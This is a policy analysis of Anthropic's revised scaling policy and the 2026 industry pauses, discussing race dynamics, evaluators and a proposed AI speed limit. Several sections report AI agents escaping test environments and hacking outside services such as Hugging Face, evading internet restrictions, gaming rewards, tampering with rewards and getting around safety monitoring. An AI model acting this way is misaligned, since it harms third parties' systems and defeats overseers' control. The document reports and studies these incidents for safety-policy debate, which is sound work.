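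| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay its own highly capable models until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

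In February, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into a single year.

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless. This is the situation in Karnofsky's minefield, and Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in it. In early 2023 Karnofsky wanted companies to hold back any system that they couldn't convincingly show to be safe. Under the appendix, however, Anthropic must hold back only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it may continue when it doesn't know how advanced or careful they are. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies.

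### Later versions and the threshold

Version 3.4, of July 2026, keeps the same conditions for a delay. Since April, the appendix has also said that these conditions don't prevent Anthropic from pausing in other cases, and that the company "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This is a useful statement of intent, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has strongly considered a pause.

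The July version changed the threshold. Suppose AI tools make research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but new ideas are getting harder to find, so overall progress stays at its usual pace. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Its reasoning is sensible enough, since a steady trend may continue. But the promises of delay apply only to highly capable models, so making the threshold harder to cross also narrows those promises.

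The threshold began to matter in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said that this model probably hadn't met it. The two statements are compatible, and the prospectus may satisfy the part of the first condition that concerns Anthropic's own models. Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor was about to catch up, which is hard to get while companies keep their best models private.

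UA.News relayed a TechCrunch report that Anthropic was considering updating the policy again to preserve human control over frontier model development (*Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*).

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said the original plan had partly worked. The policy had pushed the company to build better safeguards and had encouraged other companies and some governments to adopt similar frameworks. But Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade competitors and governments to act, and this mostly didn't happen.

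Anthropic's models, for example, eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological risk, so those tests could no longer settle whether that risk was low or high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but such trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished, and the results were still ambiguous. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but uncertainty about a risk is a weak argument for asking a whole industry to slow down.

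US national politics had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND said that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

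Anthropic's main argument in the policy is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put the point more strongly to Time, in remarks quoted by NDTV in *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. He said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

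This closely follows the minefield essay, in which Karnofsky also feared what incautious developers would do with the lead and described how hard it is to tell whether a system is dangerous. The solution he hoped for, rules that bind everyone, reappears as the list of recommendations for the industry.

The texts differ in how much they claim. Karnofsky had worried just as much that a careful company might cause the disaster itself. His argument was also about cautious actors as a group, whereas Anthropic applied it to a single company. The policy says only that a lone pause could make the world less safe, and acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen". Kaplan went further by claiming that stopping wouldn't help anyone, which rules out the possibility that a pause could buy a little time, persuade a government or remove one source of danger.

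NDTV also reported that the American defence secretary had given Anthropic until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its models or lose a government contract. The timing looks bad, but neither the policy nor Kaplan's statement connects this ultimatum to the withdrawn promise, and the dispute over military use was about different restrictions.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and published a long post defending it on the day of its release. He said the biggest change was the move away from implied promises of a unilateral pause, and he presented the revision mainly as a fix for design flaws.

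The most interesting flaw concerned incentives. As Williams and Freund summarise the argument, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have brought very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This matters most when test results are ambiguous, because the people interpreting them know the consequences of a "yes" for their colleagues, and the public may then get a report that makes the model look safer than it is. A company might be more honest about a danger if it could admit to it without having to stop.

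That is plausible, but removing the consequence isn't the only solution. Someone else could decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, such as the outside auditor that Karnofsky allowed for in his 2023 sample standard. The new policy also keeps some of the temptation, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that it adds little to the danger its rivals pose, so it still gains from believing this.

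Events later in 2026 gave the incentive argument a first test, with mixed results. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, when doing so didn't oblige it to stop. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days earlier, had already judged it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had crossed their early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. If METR's suspicion was right, a company may not promptly admit to crossing a threshold even when the admission doesn't oblige it to stop. Anthropic had also raised the threshold that July, so the difference between its judgement and METR's may partly reflect different readings of a changing threshold.

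Karnofsky wrote that things might be different if there were broad political will to regulate AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as safety required. Without that will, he feared overreaching could do harm. He also wrote that society couldn't leave these decisions to the companies. One reader thought that last point was far too important to appear as a single sentence two-thirds of the way through the piece.

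### How it fits his earlier writing

Some readers thought Karnofsky had reversed himself, because his Carnegie paper on if-then commitments had included delays when safeguards weren't ready. In the online discussion of his post, he replied that his writing on these commitments had always relied on voluntary promises leading to government action, and had generally included escape clauses.

His earlier work mostly supports him. In February 2023 he advised companies to keep such commitments generally non-binding, and the sample standard he described that June let a company abandon it openly. That October he also presented responsible scaling policies as a way to build agreement on regulation.

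Karnofsky has changed his mind about how much a written promise achieves, though he never argued that a company should stop no matter what its rivals did. In 2022 he thought that people inside a company would find it hard to break a promise once they had made it. In 2023 he thought that getting a conditional pause into the industry's own standards would be a major gain, even if governments did little more. By 2026 governments had done little to require pauses. By his earlier reasoning, that is when such a promise would have mattered most. He answers that the promise had begun to distort what Anthropic reported and had little chance of becoming law.

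### Whether the promise was ever binding

Much of the anger was about what Anthropic's staff had led people to believe. One commenter recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees said the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast, so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. When the commenter asked about the supposed understanding that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier forward, employees replied that any such assurance was vague, but that the policy was an explicit commitment people should hold Anthropic to. Another commenter said people had made career decisions because of the policy.

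Karnofsky accepted in his post that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. In the discussion, he said he thought the complaints probably contained some truth, but was surprised how few people gave specifics about who had promised what. He had always expected the policy to change fundamentally, as other new projects of his had.

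Its defenders could point out that the policy had contained an escape clause from the start, and that Anthropic could revise the whole document. However, the original 2023 clause covered only an extreme emergency, and Anthropic didn't widen it until the second version, in October 2024. Someone who took a job in early 2024 because of the policy could have read only the narrower exception.

Anthropic did not use the clause in February 2026 either. The clause applied only if a particular rival was passing a threshold, and Anthropic would have had to admit the overall level of risk. Instead, it rewrote the policy before that situation arose. Having an exception is not a reason to remove the rule as well. One critic objected more basically that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. That objection applies to every voluntary policy, including the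 new one.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Reporting a high risk would also attract much less attention than a pause, which might have pushed governments to act. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and some might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without adding new reporting. They also thought that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation that would solve it.

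They still preferred an honest change to a promise they had already doubted Anthropic would keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, especially because these can cover models that a company uses only internally. Their judgement is persuasive if Anthropic was unlikely to pause, but the trade looks much worse to someone who thought it probably would have.

The damage to trust was still evident in October 2026, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the withdrawn commitments in a list of decisions that made him ask what kind of company Anthropic was. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described the list and Dario Amodei's reply, which named choices that had cost the company money, including a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were substantial, but thought that other considerations had forced several of the choices. He considered Anthropic's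 safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Costly choices are better evidence of caution than any policy, but they don't show what the company will do when caution would cost it more.

### A promise that others can match

Anthropic's 2025 policy didn't promise a pause that would continue regardless of what careless rivals did. The minefield picture gives a good reason not to promise that, but the policy's escape clause already covered a rival that was about to build a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. The fear of leaving the lead to such a rival therefore can't by itself explain the move to version 3.0. The ambiguous tests, the unattainable security standards and the incentive to understate danger explain it better, and none of them depends on a race.

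The picture fits at least as well with a matching promise, in which a company says it will stay careful as long as its serious rivals do. Both versions of the policy contain something like this. As Williams and Freund observed, the old policy began with strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if competitors fell short. The new one begins with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors have them or Anthropic is clearly ahead.

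Suppose five equally matched companies all adopt the old rule. If each begins with strong safeguards, none has an excuse to lower them, so all five stay careful. If they all adopt the new rule and begin without strong safeguards, none has to add any, because each is waiting for evidence that the others have done so. The companies may be equally willing to be careful in both cases. Anthropic's fixed commitments and public goals reduce this problem, but its promise to match competitors doesn't solve it.

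In Fudenberg and Koh's example, slowing down first leaves the leader about 1.5 per cent worse off if its rival keeps racing. The same figures imply that the leader does about 7 per cent better than by racing throughout if the rival slows down once it has caught up. The leader should therefore slow down first if it sees more than roughly a 17 per cent chance that the rival will follow. The exact number means little outside the example, but a company doesn't need to be confident that its rivals will follow for a matching promise to be worthwhile. If a rival ignores the danger and is certain to keep racing, the leader loses by slowing down first.

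So the disagreement is mostly about the rivals. Karnofsky had said in 2025 that they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help. They sound a lot like Companies A and B in Karnofsky's essay, each kept from slowing down by the other. An agreement between the two companies still wouldn't bind a less worried third company.

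Amodei's own account of Anthropic's strategy also supports making a promise that others can match. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company meant to set an example that competitors would copy, and denied that it was trying to build safe AI faster than others could build the unsafe kind. Competitors would copy it partly because job candidates who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice told the companies they had turned down why they had done so. If this works as well as he claims, a credible promise to pause should help attract such candidates, and withdrawing it gives up some of the pressure on competitors. Amodei now wanted AI development to slow down, but he still thought a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

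The most direct evidence would be other companies' replies if Anthropic ever asked them to match its promise. A refusal from a close competitor would support Kaplan, while an offer to match on reasonable terms would suggest that Anthropic gave up too early. If competitors weaken their own conditions for stopping and cite Anthropic's change, that would be evidence that the old promise had restrained them too. If they keep those conditions, the promise probably mattered less to them than its defenders hoped.

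Competitors' response to an actual halt would be better evidence than either. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The case against promising such pauses would be stronger if competitors used the time to pull ahead, and weaker if they also held back. The pause is a limited test of Kaplan's claim, though, because he was talking about training, which a company can continue while its releases are paused.

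## Developers slow down after their own systems reach outside targets, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services that OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune (2026). The news led Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry.

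### Accidents during safety tests

Karnofsky's division between cautious and incautious actors would have been a poor guide to which companies had these accidents. They included Anthropic, the company that best fitted his description of a careful lab. Its models ran without their usual safeguards so that testers could measure how dangerous they were, which is the kind of work Karnofsky called threat assessment. The companies had these accidents while looking for the dangers that the mines in his picture represent.

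Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AI systems are likely to reach outside targets because cybersecurity tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. A company that tested less would probably have fewer accidents to report, so the number of accidents is a bad measure of a company's carelessness.

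The minefield image also fits less well because Karnofsky's mines are all big enough to endanger every racer, while these accidents hurt no one and did little economic damage, and OpenAI's helped Anthropic find its own. Amodei thought every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His fears would be better matched by a minefield where the mines get bigger further in. The early mines would then be useful if people changed course after hitting one.

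The incidents support Karnofsky's premise that dangerous systems are hard to recognise. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. On 31 August, it had already reported an experiment in which it deliberately trained a model to show a dangerous pattern, as Karnofsky had suggested in 2022. It used 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model tried to attack other systems, tamper with its own rewards and get around safety monitoring to score well. Anthropic ran several of its released models through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none misbehaved as badly. It concluded that rewarding a lot of cheating in training can make a model willing to do harm, though it didn't think cheating was the only cause of the incidents.

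### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Before 2026, no leading developer had announced that it had stopped training a model for safety reasons. Two developers made such announcements in 2026. Several of their pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success.

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
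| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Over by the announcement |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks for most of the work, longer for some |
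| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear on 1 December whether it had ended |
| OpenAI, reported in late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved for the time being |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |

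OpenAI described the first two pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It made them partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because it had decided on 7 August that Astra, its next model, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the Critical level of its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

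OpenAI wrote that the pauses caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and it now requires automated monitoring that adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. This overhead is an alignment tax of the kind Leike described four years earlier. It falls mostly on the company's internal work, where there are no customers who could switch to a cheaper supplier.

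The slowdowns were also short and partial. Smaller training runs continued throughout. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only some smaller experiments were still on hold by the time the largest run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning.

OpenAI had some evidence that Astra was safer. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, the previous model tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of attempts, while Astra never did. But OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to respect such limits, so Karnofsky's King Lear problem applies, and the perfect test score may not carry over to real use. Before the end of the month, OpenAI had shelved the planned release of Astra's successor. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), from the opinion newsletter Moveable Feed, relayed reports that OpenAI's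 researchers had found serious risks during testing.

The September pause was broader and followed more accidents. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and OpenAI's systems had also entered government websites without permission.

In 2023 Karnofsky suggested asking whether a company would make the same decision if it only wanted commercial success. OpenAI may well have cared about the danger, but it had enough selfish reasons to pause anyway. A company whose systems break into other people's computers risks losing customers and facing lawsuits, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Staff resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers were adding to the pressure, according to *OpenAI seizes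 on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

Some of Anthropic's earlier decisions are better evidence of caution because it made them before anyone had heard of the incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model had learned to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, while its product teams stopped developing most new features. If rivals didn't know about these decisions at the time, they could hardly have copied them.

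The best evidence is the delay to a training run that Anthropic announced on 30 November. The company expected the extra weeks to make its next model safer by allowing time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. In February, by contrast, Jared Kaplan had said that if Anthropic stopped training models, it wouldn't help anyone.

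*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival is three months behind and doesn't slow down, Anthropic will lose half its lead. But the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, in an essay asking for laws that would slow its rivals too, so it also had some value as advertising.

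### What rivals did in the meantime

In late July, many people in the industry thought that no company could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that none raced. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down alone. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders later said they had paused without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

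It is hard to say whether Anthropic followed OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement came days after Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. At the end of August, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, so it may have been holding back some work when it said it didn't need to. Its own incidents also gave it a reason to pause that was unrelated to OpenAI. The post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* described Anthropic's training pause as similar to OpenAI's but apparently smaller.

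Google seems to have kept releasing new models while at least one of OpenAI's remained unreleased. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile and not very reliable account of Amodei's proposals, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents.

That is weak evidence for Karnofsky's concern, although it looks like the outcome he feared. Google must have started work on at least some of these models before its rivals paused, and it released the last of them 12 days before Anthropic announced its delay. Nothing suggests that Google hurried because the others had stopped. A company with a lead of several months also can't lose it by pausing for a few weeks, even if its rivals try hard to catch up. These pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly and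 keep its position, but not what would happen if it stopped for a year.

### The letter and Amodei's three steps

Karnofsky's story of Companies A and B, two reluctant racers, described the mood of 2026 surprisingly well. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

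The letter's signatories said that intense competition between companies and between countries made it hard for any one company or country to slow down. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI that builds AI. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They wanted to make a deal possible but didn't propose its terms, so the letter falls a step short of what Karnofsky called avoiding races.

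By September, some of them wanted to go further. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki's view that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Siddiqui relayed a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. The next day, 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack, and AI's growing ability to speed up the development of its successors. He proposed three steps:

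1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify them.

Only the second step is avoiding races in Karnofsky's sense. The first is closer to his monitoring, though it would help companies trust a deal, and the third combines monitoring with avoiding races at the level of governments. Amodei faced the same legal obstacle as Karnofsky, and wrote that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. He was more selective than Karnofsky about whom to include. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*,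 he insisted that no slowdown should let China overtake America and its allies, and he wanted to keep advanced chips out of China.

Amodei thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He compared studying those models to doing experiments on bacteria to learn human psychology. He now thought that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Scott Alexander had reconstructed much the same argument for racing first and slowing down later in 2023, and doubted it. Six weeks and a pause in releases are a start, but far less than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

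The replies were more supportive than the actions that followed. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the first step. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would not prevent accidents during training and testing, which is when the 2026 accidents happened. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was also supportive. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

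Zuckerberg's reply fits Karnofsky's 2025 view that not everyone secretly wanted to slow down. But the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic now sounded more like the developers in Karnofsky's 2022 story, who raced reluctantly. That would make a deal between their companies more valuable than he had recently thought, though Meta could be the unconvinced third company left out of it.

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, conceding that a company has more power to improve its rivals' behaviour when it leads them, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. This is a significant admission because the case for a careful company had relied on its adding very little speed, and Amodei heads the company that best fits that description. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic's approach encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence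 as well as towards better safety practices. He thought that was a bad bargain because even Anthropic's practices were inadequate.

Within hours, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied with their own proposal. They wanted limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could relax as safety methods improved. They also wanted each company to prove that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold of ability, which is close to the burden of proof that Karnofsky had proposed in February 2023. Altman and Brockman argued that shared standards would keep careful companies from losing ground to less careful ones.

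They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki admitted that perplexity was hard to compare between companies and missed some of what makes recent models capable. OpenAI also calculated its published figures from its own private code, so nobody outside could check them, and the proposal had no means of enforcement. A deal between A and B needs a measure that both companies trust, and perplexity isn't one yet.

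### Evaluators inside the companies

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the accord includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Working with an auditor doesn't slow a company down, so the pledge alone does little to avoid a race. It could still help with a later agreement, because companies that fear each other need a way to check that the others are keeping their word.

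CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Customer data, legal advice and the design of the models remained off limits. METR could publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic could remove certain kinds of information, but if it did, METR could say so and criticise the decision.

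Only METR had this much access. Anthropic's other evaluators did narrower work, and some needed the company's permission to publish. CNA also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Karnofsky had warned in 2023 that a company might pick a lenient auditor.

The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

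That is a sensible reason if one accepts Karnofsky's advice to keep such information from incautious actors. But a rival would want the same information before agreeing to slow down. Restraint can depend on finding out soon enough when a rival cheats, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An evaluator who sees everything could solve this problem by reporting only whether a company is keeping to an agreement. The rival would have to trust the evaluator's judgement without seeing the evidence, which would be easier if the other company hadn't chosen the evaluator.

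### Governments and a speed limit

Governments had already shown that they could stop a frontier model. Fortune reported that earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with American export controls. American officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Both restrictions applied to particular models and did not set a pace for the industry as a whole.

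The response to Amodei's September essay was discouraging. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reported that President Trump had rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Both sides saw the proposal mainly through what Karnofsky had called the competition frame. The two governments did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could spread warnings of the kind Anthropic got from OpenAI. By the end of November, calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington, but American states had still done most of the regulating.

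Amodei's second essay proposed a federal law setting a speed limit on AI. Under a trial rule it adopted for itself, Anthropic has to wait 14 days before any new model that advances the frontier can help make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it.

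The rule slows research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research r times as fast as the old one does, a wait of T days sets the work back by T × (1 − 1/r) days:

| Research speed with the new model | Setback from a 14-day wait | Setback from a 60-day wait | Setback from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
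| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule therefore delays work only a little while each model improves research slightly, and more once AI begins to speed up its own development. That is a good property for a speed limit, and it lets one company adopt the rule alone without losing much time. But each model delays the work by at most the length of the wait, so Anthropic's 14 days wouldn't provide much protection if models became dangerous within a generation or two.

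Unlike voluntary pauses, a law would apply the same wait to Google, Meta and xAI. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei had said a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would enforce the limit. He also feared that the biggest companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Mowshowitz worried about the risk reports that Amodei's law would require. He thought xAI, Meta or even Anthropic could satisfy the wording of such a law while ignoring its purpose, and he wanted to know how anyone would enforce it.
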